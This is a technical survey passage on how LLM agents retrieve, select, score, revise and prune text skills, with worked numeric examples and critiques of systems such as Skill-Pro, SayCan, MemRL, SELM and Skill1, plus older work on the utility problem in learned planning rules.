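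2. For each capability, it writes a pseudo-skill, a guess at what a suitable skill would look like.
3. The software scores every real skill by its similarity to the pseudo-skill plus twice its similarity to the request, and keeps the best 20 for each capability.
4. It rescales both similarities to run from 0 to 1 within each list, adds a keyword score for the key terms on the same scale, and ranks the 20 again.
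5. It takes the top skill from each list, then the second from each, until it has five different skills.

For the cold tomato, the model might list the pseudo-skills "hold an object" and "lower its temperature". The first would closely resemble the skill pick-up, which a search using the request alone would never have found.

The final ranking can still place such a skill below other candidates, because similarity to the request counts twice as much as similarity to the pseudo-skill. If pick-up matches its pseudo-skill better than any other candidate but is the least similar to the request, and gets nothing for key terms, it scores 1 + 2 × 0 = 1. A candidate halfway up both scales scores 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5.

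The request needs this weight because pseudo-skills alone are a poor guide. On SkillUsage, a benchmark with about 34,000 skills, searching with them found 48.9% of the needed skills in the top five, compared with 52.7% for the plain request. The full method found 60.4%. The table gives the same measure for two embedding models, before and after adding SkillDreamer:

| Embedding model | SkillUsage | SkillRet | SkillNet-Gym |
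|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, for general use | 52.7% → 60.4% | 59.1% → 66.9% | 48.6% → 60.9% |
| R3-Embedding, trained to find skills | 55.5% → 60.0% | 81.8% → 82.8% | 54.7% → 66.4% |

SkillDreamer also helps the agent use the five skills it has found. It instructs the agent to state, before each action, which capability the current step needs and to check whether one of the skills provides it. The software repeats this instruction every five actions. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on SkillUsage, this raised the share of runs in which the agent opened any skill from 54.8% to 77.4%, and the share of tasks completed from 38.5% to 41.4%.

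Better search led to smaller gains in completed tasks:

| Skills offered | SkillUsage, GPT-5.5 | SkillUsage, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SkillNet-Gym, GPT-5.5 | SkillNet-Gym, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 27.5% | 69.5% | 61.0% |
| Closest to the request | 48.1% | 37.1% | 69.5% | 59.3% |
| Chosen by SkillDreamer | 50.6% | 41.4% | 72.9% | 66.1% |
| The benchmark's correct skills | 59.0% | 46.3% | 66.1% | 61.0% |

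SkillUsage has 84 usable tasks, so GPT-5.5's gain over the plain search is about two tasks. On SkillNet-Gym, the skills labeled as correct did not help either model, and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with them than with no skills. A selector that always chose the labeled skill would have gained nothing, because the labels show which skill fits a task, not whether it improves the result.

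## Choosing a skill by estimated value

A skill's description can match the current situation perfectly even if the skill has failed most of the times the agent used it. A selector that records past results can estimate what each skill is likely to achieve, as well as how closely its description matches the situation.

### A shortlist by similarity, then a choice by value

Mi and colleagues give Skill-Pro a second selection rule, which works in two stages. The selector first keeps the k skills whose activation conditions are most similar to the current state s:

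Ω⁽ᵏ⁾ = TopK Sim(s, I_ω)

It then takes the skill with the highest estimated value from this shortlist:

ω = argmax Q(s, ω), where ω ranges over Ω⁽ᵏ⁾

Q(s, ω) is the option value, the expected return from starting skill ω in state s.

Suppose the agent from the previous section is now holding the tomato and has to make it cold, in a kitchen with a fridge but no freezer. The numbers are invented:

| Skill | Similarity | Estimated value |
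|---|---|---|
| chill (uses a freezer) | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| cool (uses a fridge) | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| pick-up | 0.52 | 0.73 |

If the selector uses similarity alone, it chooses chill, which cannot work here. With k = 2, it compares the values of chill and cool and correctly chooses cool. With k = 3, it chooses pick-up, which barely matches the situation and is useless to an agent whose hands are full.

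A correct Q for this state would rank pick-up below cool, because pick-up could only waste a step or two before the agent chose again. The value of 0.73 must therefore come from other situations, such as simple fetching jobs. The shortlist keeps the selector from using an estimate that has little to do with the current state. If all the values were correct for that state, the shortlist would only save computation. A larger k makes the choice depend more on the estimates.

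Mi and colleagues do not compare their two rules or say which one their experiments used, what k was, or how to compute Q. Evidence for choosing by value therefore has to come from other systems.

### Where the values come from

The simplest estimate of a skill's value is a running average of the rewards the agent earned with it. It needs one number per skill, but it ignores the state, so pick-up would have the same value whether the agent's hands were full or empty.

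A selector can instead keep a separate estimate for each kind of situation. Guo and colleagues' rule for loading a skill does this by averaging results from the most similar past questions. These estimates are more relevant but need more data. With 30 skills and eight kinds of task, a selector would need 240 averages instead of 30.

Developers can also train a model to choose the skill. A trained selector can generalize to states that weren't in its training data, but training takes many attempts, and the selector may need more when the library changes.

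### Multiplying relevance by the chance of success

An early system of this kind controlled a robot. Researchers at Google introduced SayCan in 2022 for a mobile robot working in an office kitchen. The robot had a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge", and SayCan scored each one by multiplying two numbers:

score = (probability that the skill is a useful next step) × (probability that it will succeed from here)

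A language model scored each skill using the user's instruction and the skill's description. A value function learned by reinforcement learning also scored each skill, using what the robot could see. The robot ran the skill with the highest combined score, added it to the list of completed steps, and scored all the skills again. It stopped when "done" scored highest.

Suppose a user has spilled a drink and no sponge is within reach. The language model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3. The value function gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. A language model given only the instruction has no information about where the sponge is, so it cannot determine that this step is necessary.

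SayCan's two numbers correspond to relevance and executability. Its value function estimated whether the skill itself would succeed, not whether the whole job would. Because SayCan multiplies the two numbers, a skill scores 0 if either number is 0, however high the other is. If similarity stands in for relevance in the kitchen example, chill scores 0.34, cool 0.46 and pick-up 0.38, so the product correctly selects cool without a shortlist.

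### Adding value to similarity

More recent systems for text often use a weighted sum. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, apply one to stored experiences instead of three-part skills. Each entry in the agent's memory contains a past request, a record of what the agent did, and a value Q. The model's weights stay fixed, and each new task goes through four steps:

1. The software finds the entries whose requests are most similar to the new one and discards any below a similarity threshold. If none remain, the model works without memory.
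2. It rescales the similarities and the values to a common scale and computes (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × Q for each entry.
3. It puts the entries with the highest scores in the prompt, and the model attempts the task.
4. It updates every entry it put in the prompt. A language model also summarises the attempt, and the software stores the summary as a new entry.

With λ = 0.5, and rescaling over just the three kitchen skills, chill scores −0.20, cool 0.31 and pick-up −0.10.

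The update rule is:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward for the task and α is the step size. If Q is 0.5, α is 0.1 and the reward is 1, the new value is 0.55. This rule is the Q-learning update for options without the term for the discounted value of the state where the option ends. Zhang and colleagues can leave that term out because they treat each task as a single decision. But without discounting, a success that takes 50 steps counts as much as one that takes six.

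The researchers compared five values of λ from 0 to 1, and the agent did best at 0.5. With similarity alone (λ = 0), its success rate levelled off early, and with values close to 1 it became erratic. In another test, they removed both the rescaling and the similarity threshold, and the share of failed tasks in a given round that the agent had previously solved rose from 4.1% to 7.3%.

They also froze the memory after training and tested it on new tasks. The table gives success rates. MemP is an earlier memory system that they use as the counterpart without learned values:

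| New tasks | No memory | Similarity search | MemP | MemRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 48.5% | 47.9% | 49.4% | 50.8% |
| Operating-system commands | 67.3% | 71.3% | 72.0% | 74.6% |
| Databases | 84.1% | 92.0% | 92.8% | 94.2% |
| Household games | 83.6% | 95.0% | 92.1% | 97.9% |

MemRL scored highest in every row, but a plain similarity search already gave most of the improvement over having no memory. The household percentages are consistent with a test set of 140 games. If that is its size, MemRL won four more games than the similarity search.

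Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, use a similar sum for a library of text skills. Each skill belongs to a task category or is marked "general". The software considers only general skills and those in the task's category, and puts the three with the highest scores in the prompt:

score = 0.4 × relevance + 0.6 × u

The utility u is a moving average of past rewards. After each batch of tasks, the software updates it for every skill the agent used:

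u ← 0.6u + 0.4r̄

Here r̄ is the average reward on the tasks in the batch for which the software retrieved that skill. If u is 0.5 and the rewards are 1, 1 and 0.25, r̄ is 0.75 and the new utility is 0.6.

In the kitchen example, this rule gives chill 0.58, cool 0.67 and pick-up 0.65. Cool scores only slightly higher than pick-up, and pick-up would score higher if the weight on utility rose above about 0.65.

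Hu and colleagues measured how much utility contributed on spreadsheet tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. The full system solved 56.5% of them. When they set the weight on utility to zero, so that the selector used only relevance, it solved 49.2%, a drop of 7.3 points. Removing utility from the whole system, including from the decisions about which skills to keep, lowered this to 46.3%. The paper's discussion gives the loss from choosing without utility as "only 2.9 points", but that is the difference between the two reduced versions. The results have no error margins, although the same full system scored 56.8% in the paper's main comparison, which suggests that at least some of the random variation is small.

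### Training the model to choose

MemRL and SELM both leave the model's weights fixed and calculate the choice with a formula. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Skill1*, train a single model to choose skills, use them and write new ones. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and an empty library. For each task, the model does the following:

1. It writes a search query, such as "tips for heating an object with microwave then placing it".
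2. A fixed embedding model returns the five closest skills, and the model being trained ranks them.
3. The model attempts the task with the top skill in its prompt.
4. It writes a new skill based on the attempt. The software adds the skill to the library only if the attempt succeeded.

All the training signals come from r, which is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. The query and the actions both receive r itself as their reward, so the model learns to write queries that lead to success. For the ranking, the software keeps a utility U for each skill and updates it for all five candidates after each attempt:

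U ← 0.95U + 0.05r

The model's ranking reward is highest when it ranks the candidates in order of utility, and mistakes near the top reduce it the most. The reward for the new skill is r − Û, where Û is the highest utility among the five candidates. A success (r = 1) therefore gives the new skill a reward of only 0.1 if the best candidate has a utility of 0.9, but 0.7 if that utility is 0.3. This encourages the model to write skills for tasks that the library does not yet handle well.

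Software could earn the maximum ranking reward every time by sorting the five skills by U, without reading the task. A model that ranks the highest-U skill lower because it is wrong for this kitchen loses reward. Only the query, which comes before the ranking, is rewarded for suiting the particular task.

On ALFWorld, a set of household text games, the full system succeeded 97.5% of the time. Its success rate was 94.0% without the ranking reward and 91.8% without the selection stage. The 3.5-point drop from removing the ranking reward is the best measure of what learning to rank by utility contributes. Shi and colleagues did not test sorting the candidates by U, so it is unclear whether training the model to rank them works better than a formula. HiPER, which has no skill library, did about as well on the same benchmark with a model of the same size.

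### Too few trials

Suppose cool really succeeds 58% of the time and chill 41%. If the agent tries each ten times, chill will do at least as well as cool in nearly 30% of cases. With 100 tries each, this happens only about 1% of the time.

Few libraries get enough use for each skill to be tried 100 times. Skill1's training on household games runs 256 attempts per step for 100 to 150 steps, or roughly 26,000 to 38,000 attempts. Its library holds up to 5,000 skills, so a full library would average only five to eight uses per skill. Actual use is very uneven, and by the end of training the agent had used one skill for heating plates 593 times.

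Shi and colleagues get more data from each attempt by updating all five candidates, including the four the agent did not use. SELM averages rewards over a batch and limits the library to 30 skills, so each skill receives more trials. MemRL adds an entry after every attempt, so many entries have hardly any record, and it relies on similarity to make up for this.

The step size, α, also matters. Zhang and colleagues show that if the average reward stays constant, the variance of a moving average settles at no more than α/(2 − α) times the variance of a single reward. With Skill1's α of 0.05, this limit is 1/39, so the estimate is about as reliable as a plain average of 39 results. With SELM's α of 0.4, it is 1/4, although each of SELM's results is itself an average over part of a batch. Hu and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.8. Accuracy was highest at 0.4 and about three to four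 points lower at either end.

A new skill has no results, so its starting value determines whether the agent will try it. The formula by Guo and colleagues starts every skill at 0.5, and the value moves away from that only as evidence accumulates. This prevents one lucky success from giving a new skill a perfect score.

### Sharing the credit

When the agent has several skills in its prompt, the reward doesn't show which of them helped. SELM gives each of the three retrieved skills the full reward. If only one of them helps, but the software always retrieves the three together, they all receive the same updates.

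Hu and colleagues print four skills from a finished spreadsheet library, and their utilities suggest that estimated value can be a poor guide to choosing a skill. Three of the skills, which cover general output rules, date ranges and matching data between sheets, have utilities of 0.43, 0.44 and 0.44, so utility hardly affects the choice between them. The fourth has a utility of 0.70, although its text is mostly a log of changes to the library, such as which skills to edit or downgrade. That text seems unlikely to have made the agent so much better at spreadsheets. The score may instead reflect the tasks the skill happened to be used on, or a starting value that has barely changed.

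Skill1 puts only one skill in the prompt, but its update also gives the other four candidates credit for the result, which they could not have influenced. Shi and colleagues justify this by treating retrieval as evidence that a skill is relevant to the same kind of task. If an unused candidate has a utility of 0.40 and the agent succeeds 20 times in a row with a different skill from the same shortlist, the unused candidate's utility rises to 0.78. A skill's utility, U, therefore partly measures how well the agent does on tasks for which the skill is retrieved, regardless of the skill's content.

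Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty in MemRL and suggest Shapley values as a future solution. An item's Shapley value is its average contribution to the result over all possible orders of adding the items. Calculating it for three memories requires results for all eight combinations, including the empty one, and each combination needs several runs because the results are noisy. The paired comparisons by Guo and colleagues need only two runs, but they test only one skill at a time.

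### Easy tasks inflate a score

A running average also depends on which tasks the agent used the skill for. Zhang and colleagues write the value that a memory m approaches in the long run as:

Q(m) = Σ E[r | s, m] × Pr(s | m)

E[r | s, m] is the average reward when the agent uses the memory on task s, and Pr(s | m) is the share of the memory's uses that come from that task.

Suppose skill A succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and 80% of the tasks the agent uses it for are easy. Its value is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. The agent uses skill B only for hard tasks, and it succeeds on 50% of them, so its value is 0.5. When the next hard task arrives, a selector that compares these values chooses A, even though B is more likely to succeed.

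In MemRL, Zhang and colleagues grouped memories by Q value and found that the success rate rose from 21.5% in the lowest group to 88.1% in the highest. They take this as evidence that Q can identify useful memories, but the same pattern would appear even if the memories had no effect, because memories retrieved for easy tasks would have both high values and high success rates. The comparison of different values of λ is better evidence because it changes the selection rule while keeping the tasks the same.

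SELM's categories reduce this problem because skills in the same category are mostly compared on the same kinds of task. The categories do not help with differences in difficulty within a category, or with general skills, whose rewards can come from any kind of task. MemRL's similarity threshold helps in a similar way by limiting the use of memories on unrelated tasks. Skill1 has no categories and relies on its search to return five skills that apply to similar tasks.

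A more direct solution is to subtract the reward the agent would have earned without the skill. In the example, if the agent alone succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, A's benefit is zero, while B's is 20 percentage points on hard tasks. The paired comparisons by Guo and colleagues measure something close to this difference. Skill-Pro's pruning score instead subtracts a running average of rewards. This needs no second run, but it does not adjust for each task's difficulty.

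### Skills the agent never tries

A selector that always picks the skill with the highest estimated value may never retry a skill that failed on its first trial, like the unlucky option in Liu and Jing's example.

The standard remedy is a bonus for rarely tried skills. A common version, called an *upper confidence bound* or UCB, scores each skill as:

average reward + c√(ln N / n)

N is the total number of choices so far, n is the number of times the agent has chosen this skill, and c sets the size of the bonus. Suppose c = 1 and there are two skills. The agent has tried A 50 times, with an average of 0.7, and B twice, with an average of 0.5. A scores 0.98 and B scores 1.91, so the agent tries B. If the averages stay the same, it keeps choosing B until it has tried B 18 times, then returns to A.

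Skill1's settings specify UCB during training and a greedy choice, without the UCB bonus, during testing. This makes sense because exploring lowers the success rate in the short term. Shi and colleagues do not explain how the bonus combines with the model's own ranking. Updating unused candidates also helps a little, since an unused skill's utility can rise when other skills succeed, although it can fall without the skill being used.

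MemRL and SELM have no such bonus. Zhang and colleagues describe the similarity part of their score as exploration, but it does not depend on how often the agent has tried an entry. It does vary which entries are chosen, because different requests resemble different entries. When a request repeats, however, a memory with a low value stays at a disadvantage until the other values fall or the request changes. In SELM, a relevant skill with low utility can still reach the top three, and each task tests three skills at once, although this makes it harder to tell which skill affected the result.

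The lack of exploration also weakens MemRL's theoretical guarantee. The proof that Q approaches the true average reward requires the agent to keep using each memory on each task indefinitely, which choosing only the highest-scoring memories does not ensure. Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to a changing selection policy, but the best policy they derive chooses memories at random, with higher probabilities for those with more similarity and value, while the actual system always takes those with the top scores.

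### Values that go out of date

A skill's estimated value reflects the skill, the model and the tasks as they were during the trials. Zhang and colleagues' proof assumes that the model and the mix of tasks stay fixed. The assumption is reasonable in their experiments because MemRL keeps the model frozen and adds new entries instead of rewriting old ones. It would fail if a developer replaced the model.

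SELM rewrites its skills, but its published algorithm includes no step that resets a skill's utility score after an edit, so a corrected skill starts with the score of the faulty version. SELM's large step size helps the score recover, because after four updates the old score makes up only 0.6⁴, or 13%, of the new one. But these updates happen only if the software retrieves the skill again, and the old score makes that less likely.

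In Skill1, the model changes during training, so a skill that the agent used mostly early on may have a low utility because the model was still bad at the games. With a step size of 0.05, it takes about 14 updates to halve the influence of the old results, which happens quickly for a popular skill but may never happen for a rarely used one.

Shi and colleagues add a safeguard that does not depend on the utilities. In the prompt that contains the chosen skill, they warn the model that the skill's lessons may be outdated and instruct it to use them only if they fit what it currently observes. In the plate-heating example, the skill records that the microwave worked and the stove burners did not. If the next kitchen has no microwave, the model can ignore the advice despite the skill's utility of 0.951.

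## Writing and revising skills from experience

A low estimated value shows that a skill has been failing, but not which sentence of it to change. In Skill-Pro, a language model reads the records of past attempts and proposes new wording, and a formula decides whether to keep it. Each round of learning has four stages:

1. The agent makes a batch of attempts with the current library.
2. For every skill it used, a model reviews the attempts and suggests changes, then writes several candidate versions.
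3. An acceptance test scores the candidates on the recorded attempts. The best one joins the library if its score is above zero.
4. If the library exceeds its capacity, the software removes skills with poor results.

An accepted version and its parent both stay in the library until the fourth stage removes one of them. Mi and colleagues show the history of a skill called HypothesisElimination, in which several early versions coexisted for a time and version 12 eventually survived.

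### Finding the fault in a game of Mastermind

The review stage is easiest to follow on the Mastermind game in which the agent kept repeating guesses. The agent had used StrategicPlanning, the skill for the first move. This is the complete game:

| Submission | Guess | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 2 3 4 | 0 black, 2 white |
| 2 | 1 2 3 4 | Rejected as a repeat |
| 3 | 5 6 1 2 | 1 black, 2 white |
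| 4 | 3 6 2 4 | 1 black, 1 white |
| 5 | 1 3 5 6 | 1 black, 3 white |
| 6 | 1 2 3 4 | Rejected as a repeat |
| 7 | 2 3 5 6 | 1 black, 2 white |
| 8 | 3 2 1 6 | 3 black, 0 white |
| 9 | 3 2 1 6 | Rejected as a repeat |
| 10 | 3 2 1 6 | Rejected, and the game ended |

The final reward was 0.75. A model then received the skill's text, this record and the reward, and was told to find the root cause and assign it to a part of the skill. According to the prompt, the activation condition is at fault if the skill started in the wrong situation. The procedure is at fault if the agent invented facts, missed a change or chose bad moves. The termination condition is at fault if the skill stopped too early or never stopped. The model leaves a part's suggestion empty if that part needs no change.

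| Part | Suggested change |
|---|---|
| Activation condition | None |
| Execution procedure | Keep a list of past guesses, and check every new guess against the list and the rules before submitting it |
| Termination condition | Continue after the first feedback until the list and a rule against repeats exist, but stop at once if the game rejects a guess |

Mi and colleagues call such a set of suggestions a *semantic gradient*, by analogy with the gradient used to adjust a neural network's weights. The analogy is loose because a suggestion describes the direction of a change in words but not its size, and involves no derivative.

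The diagnosis is sensible but misses a more basic fault, which is that the agent guessed codes the feedback had already ruled out. After the fifth submission, only 3 5 1 6 was consistent with all the feedback. The four pegs for 1 3 5 6 had shown that the code contained no 2, yet the agent's next two new guesses both contained a 2. A list of past guesses would have prevented the rejections, but it would not have made the agent rule out 2. The suggested procedure does say that a replacement guess should fit the known constraints, but only when the agent is about to repeat a guess.

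StrategicPlanning also probably didn't deserve the blame, because under the stop prompt's rules it had already ended when the first repeat occurred. The reviewing model could have marked the skill as irrelevant to the outcome, but it marked it as relevant. This kind of mistake is easy to make because the review prompt includes the whole game without showing which skill was active at each step.

A bad lesson may also come from one game by chance. A second prompt therefore gives a model the suggestions from the whole batch, with instructions to keep recurring problems and drop details specific to one game. Suppose three reviews recommend checking for repeats and a fourth recommends always opening with 5 6 1 2, because that guess happened to work. The merged suggestion should contain only the check. The model then writes a new activation condition, three to five steps, and a new termination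 condition. It can refine the old skill or, if that skill is irrelevant, write a new one.

### The acceptance test

A rewritten skill may sound reasonable and still make the agent play worse. Testing every candidate in new games would reveal this but would take many more attempts. Skill-Pro instead evaluates candidates using the recorded games and a formula from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method for training neural networks.

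For each recorded action aₜ in state sₜ, the test computes how much more likely the candidate text ω′ makes that action than the old text ω did:

ρₜ = π_LLM(aₜ | sₜ, ω′) / π_LLM(aₜ | sₜ, ω)

It also computes an advantage, Aₜ, which is the return from that step onward minus a running average of past returns. A positive advantage means that things went better than usual after the action. The candidate's score is:

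J(ω′) = average of min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aₜ)

The average runs over the steps of each attempt and then over the attempts in the batch. "Clip" moves any ratio below 1 − ε up to that limit and any ratio above 1 + ε down to that limit. The table shows the effect with ε = 0.2:

| Advantage | Ratio | Without clipping | With clipping | The lower one counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
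| +0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| −0.2 | 1.5 | −0.30 | −0.24 | −0.30 |
| −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.10 | −0.16 | −0.16 |

The test is deliberately pessimistic because it limits the credit for making a good action more likely but not the penalty for making a bad one more likely. For example, a batch might have two steps, with advantages of +0.3 and −0.2, and a candidate might make both recorded actions 1.5 times as likely. The candidate's score is then (0.36 − 0.30)/2 = 0.03, and it passes because the score is above zero.

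Mi and colleagues describe the test as a "trust region", PPO's term for staying close to the old policy. But a candidate that makes a good action 50 times as likely gets the same credit as one that makes it 1.2 times as likely, and either can enter the library. PPO changes the weights in many small steps and checks the ratios along the way, whereas a rewritten skill takes effect all at once.

The test also needs the model's token probabilities. Suppose that with the old text, the model assigns the four digits of a guess probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, and that the new text raises the first to 0.6. The guess's probability rises from 0.324 to 0.389, a ratio of 1.2. Developers can compute this ratio for any model whose weights they have. Among companies that sell model access, OpenAI, Google and Cohere offer token probabilities, but some others do not. For models without them, Mi and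 colleagues suggest having a model judge the candidates instead.

The exact probability of an action is a sum over all the reasoning the model might write before acting. Software can only estimate this sum, for example from a few samples, and the paper does not explain its estimation method.

### An unchanged skill can beat a candidate that passes

A candidate can get a positive score and still be worse than the old skill by the test's own measure, although Mi and colleagues say a positive score indicates that it should do better. In the two-step example, if the text does not change, every ratio is 1 and the score is the mean advantage, (0.3 − 0.2)/2 = 0.05. The candidate passed with a lower score, 0.03.

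The mean advantage is zero only when the batch goes as well as the running average. If every advantage in a batch is positive, every candidate passes, even one that makes every good action ten times less likely. If every advantage is negative, no candidate can pass, however much it improves on the old text. An improving agent tends to have batches above its running average, so the test becomes lenient when the library needs protection from bad rewrites, and it becomes strict when the agent is doing badly and most needs new skills.

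PPO itself doesn't have this problem, because it changes the weights in whatever direction raises the score and never compares the score with zero. Choosing the best of several candidates for the same skill is also safe, since the mean advantage is the same for all of them. Only the threshold is wrong, and it can be fixed by accepting a candidate if it scores higher than the unchanged skill. In the example, the threshold would be 0.05 and the candidate would fail.

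### New rules for starting and stopping need new attempts

The formula includes the probability of each action but not the selector or the termination condition, so the test does not measure the effects of changing when a skill starts or ends. A new activation condition would start the skill in situations where the old one did not. A new termination condition would keep the skill running into situations that another skill used to handle, or end it before some of the recorded actions.

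In the Mastermind game, StrategicPlanning should have controlled only the first guess. If the test uses only that step, it measures whether the rewrite makes "1 2 3 4" a more likely opening, and the rule against repeats, which was the point of the rewrite, cannot affect the result. If the test uses every step, as the published formula suggests, it compares the new text with an old text that was not in the prompt for most of those steps.

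Old experience is not useless for judging a new stopping rule, however. Sutton and colleagues give the example of two options that choose the same actions, except that one ends a step later. A run of one provides information about the other. Their update for Markov options uses this value for arriving in state s′ while option o is running:

U(s′, o) = (1 − β(s′)) × Q(s′, o) + β(s′) × max Q(s′, o′)

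Suppose continuing from s′ is worth 0.6 and the best new choice is worth 0.9. Then U is 0.9 for an old option that always ends there and 0.6 for a revised option that always continues. The same recorded step can therefore update both options, each with its own β. The method needs an exact β, option values, and experience of the actions that the revised option would take. A text skill could get an approximate β by running the reworded stop prompt on recorded states. Skill-Pro's acceptance test does not do this and keeps no option values for this purpose.

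Running the agent with the changed library avoids this difficulty. Hu and colleagues do this in SELM, which keeps a revised library only if it beats the current one on a set of selection tasks. *SkillBrew* (2026) tests skills one at a time by repeating an attempt without one of the retrieved skills and keeping everything else the same. It sorts the cases by whether the skill turned failure into success or success into failure. A model then reads both records and decides whether to keep, rewrite or remove the skill. Because the agent acts in both versions, the comparison includes what happens after the first changed action. This requires an extra attempt for every skill and task, and when the agent's behaviour is partly random, a single pair of attempts can differ by chance.

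### The pruning score

Skill-Pro also tracks how well each skill performs after it enters the library. To calculate a skill's gain in one attempt, the software subtracts a running average reward from the reward at each step when the skill was active, then averages the results. Many games give only a total reward at the end. For these, the software subtracts the running average total from the game's total and divides by the number of steps, so every skill used in the attempt gets the same gain, whether or not it helped. If a ten-step game returns 0.75 and the running average is 0.55, each skill used gains 0.02.

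The pruning score is the sum of a skill's gains divided by the number of times the agent has used it. When the library is over capacity, the software removes skills with scores of zero or less, along with near-duplicates, and then the lowest-scoring skills if it still needs space. As the agent improves, the running average rises, so a skill needs better results to add further gains. But the score also includes gains from early games, when the average was lower, and these can keep an outdated skill in the library for a long time.

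Taken literally, the rule would delete new skills before the agent has tried them, because an unused skill scores zero. The software presumably makes an exception for them. The score is still unreliable after a few uses. Suppose a skill truly adds 0.05 to the return, and returns have a standard deviation of 0.23, about the value for Mastermind. After four games, there is a 33% chance that the skill's measured average gain is negative. The chance falls to 14% after 25 games and about 1.5% after 100.

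*Self-Evolving Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Tool-Augmented Spatial Reasoning* (2026) guards against this by requiring a minimum number of uses before a high error rate can remove a skill, and it allows older skills a somewhat higher error rate. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a simpler rule that deletes a skill after five rounds in a row without use. This keeps the list short but would also delete a skill for a rare emergency. The same system merges a new skill with an existing one if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is at least 0.8. In the kitchen library, such a rule could merge the fridge skill with the freezer skill.

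### What each part contributed in Mastermind

Mi and colleagues removed parts of Skill-Pro one at a time and measured the average return in Mastermind. The numbers after ± are standard deviations.

| Version | Average return | Share of stored skills that the agent used |
|---|---|---|
| Full Skill-Pro | 0.606 ± 0.234 | 92.5% |
| Neutral summaries instead of diagnosed suggestions | 0.530 ± 0.184 | 30.6% |
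| Starting skills only, with no learning | 0.482 ± 0.197 | 56.3% |
| No acceptance test | 0.453 ± 0.167 | 22.2% |
| Oldest skill removed first, instead of lowest-scoring | 0.439 ± 0.186 | 13.1% |
| No skills | 0.388 ± 0.236 | – |

Learning without the acceptance test, or without the pruning score, did no better than keeping the starting skills. Both averages were slightly lower, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Writing new skills seems to be easy, and the benefit depends on which ones the system keeps.

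If each average covers 50 games, as in the paper's main experiments, the full version leads the versions without the test or the score by nearly four standard errors, and the version with neutral summaries by about 1.8. These standard errors cover only chance variation between games, and another learning run might produce a different library.

The comparison with neutral summaries is also flawed. It was meant to show what diagnosis adds when the model already has the facts, but the paper's sample summary gets them wrong. In the summary, the player guesses the code on the tenth turn of the game above, but the tenth submission was actually a repeat that ended the game. The summary also omits every repeat. Some of diagnosis's lead may therefore come from more accurate information rather than from assigning faults to parts.

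The test may have helped so much, despite its wrong threshold, by still ranking candidates for the same skill correctly. The version without the test lost this ranking as well as the threshold. It also admitted every candidate, so its library changed faster. A version that picked one candidate at random and accepted it about as often as the real test does would show how much the scores themselves contribute.

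The reported pass rates may reflect the threshold problem. In the full version, 59.5% of candidates passed, with a standard deviation of 49.1 percentage points, which is exactly the spread that results if every recorded value is either 0% or 100%. The paper does not specify whether each value represents a batch or a single candidate. If it represents a batch, all the candidates in a batch passed or failed together, which is what a threshold that depends on the batch's luck would produce. If it represents a single candidate, the spread is not evidence of the problem, because a single candidate can only pass or fail.

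Removing the oldest skill first is also a weak baseline to compare the pruning score against, because it discards good skills once they become the oldest. The result shows that keeping proven skills matters, but not that this score identifies them better than, say, a count of how often the agent uses each skill.

### The utility problem

The need for pruning long predates language models. In 1988, Steven Minton found that PRODIGY/EBL, a planning program that learned rules to guide its search, could become slower as it learned. Each rule saved some search, but the program had to check every rule at every step. This became known as the *utility problem*, and it is the reason for Sutton and colleagues' warning about too many macros (fixed action sequences).

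Francis and Ram, in *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems*, work out when checking learned rules takes more time than the rules save. Suppose a planner without rules searches 1,000 states, taking one unit of time for each, and learned rules cut this to 100 states, saving 900 units. If the planner checks K rules at every state and each check takes 0.05 units, the checks take 100 × 0.05 × K, or 5K, units over the whole search. With more than 180 rules, the planner is slower than it was before it learned any. A system that searches its memory only once per problem takes 0.05K units to do so, so under the same assumptions it could store 18,000 entries before it lost the benefit.

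Macros have a different drawback, because each one adds a choice at every step. *A Selective Macro-learning Algorithm and its Application to the NxN Sliding-Tile Puzzle* defines the utility of a set of macros as the search effort it saves, which can be negative. With four actions and a solution ten steps long, there are about 1.05 million sequences to try. Adding two macros raises the number of choices at each step to six. If the macros shorten the solution to seven choices, there are about 280,000 sequences to try. If they shorten it only to eight, there are about 1.68 million, so the macros make the search longer.

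A selector that uses embeddings can check every entry in a library of text skills with little computation. The library's drawbacks are longer prompts and missed or wrong starts, which need not increase in proportion to its size. Han and colleagues call the effect "an entry cost, not a steady decline", although libraries much larger than theirs did cause further losses in other tests. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* separates the problem of a single rule that takes a lot of computation from that of many rules that each take little. The distinction also applies to skills, since one set of instructions can fill 5,000 tokens, as can 50 descriptions. Skill-Pro's finished Mastermind library held only about eight skills of 102 tokens each, so it provides little evidence about pruning at a larger scale.

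PRODIGY/EBL estimated from one example how much time a rule saved, and credited the rule with that amount each time it applied. It deleted the rule when the total time spent checking it exceeded the total time credited. Gratch and DeJong (1992), in *COMPOSER*, criticise this method for relying on a single example and for ignoring how rules affect one another. They note that it could leave the planner up to ten times slower than before.

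Their own system, COMPOSER, tests a candidate rule before using it. While the planner solves training problems as usual, COMPOSER records which parts of the search the rule would have avoided, then subtracts the time needed to check the rule from the time it would have saved. It adopts the rule only when a statistical test, which they set at 90% confidence, finds that the rule benefits the current planner. After each adoption, it discards the statistics for all other candidates, because those statistics measured benefit to the old planner. In one of three test domains, where the older methods had learned harmful rules, COMPOSER adopted none. It did better than the rival methods in all three domains.

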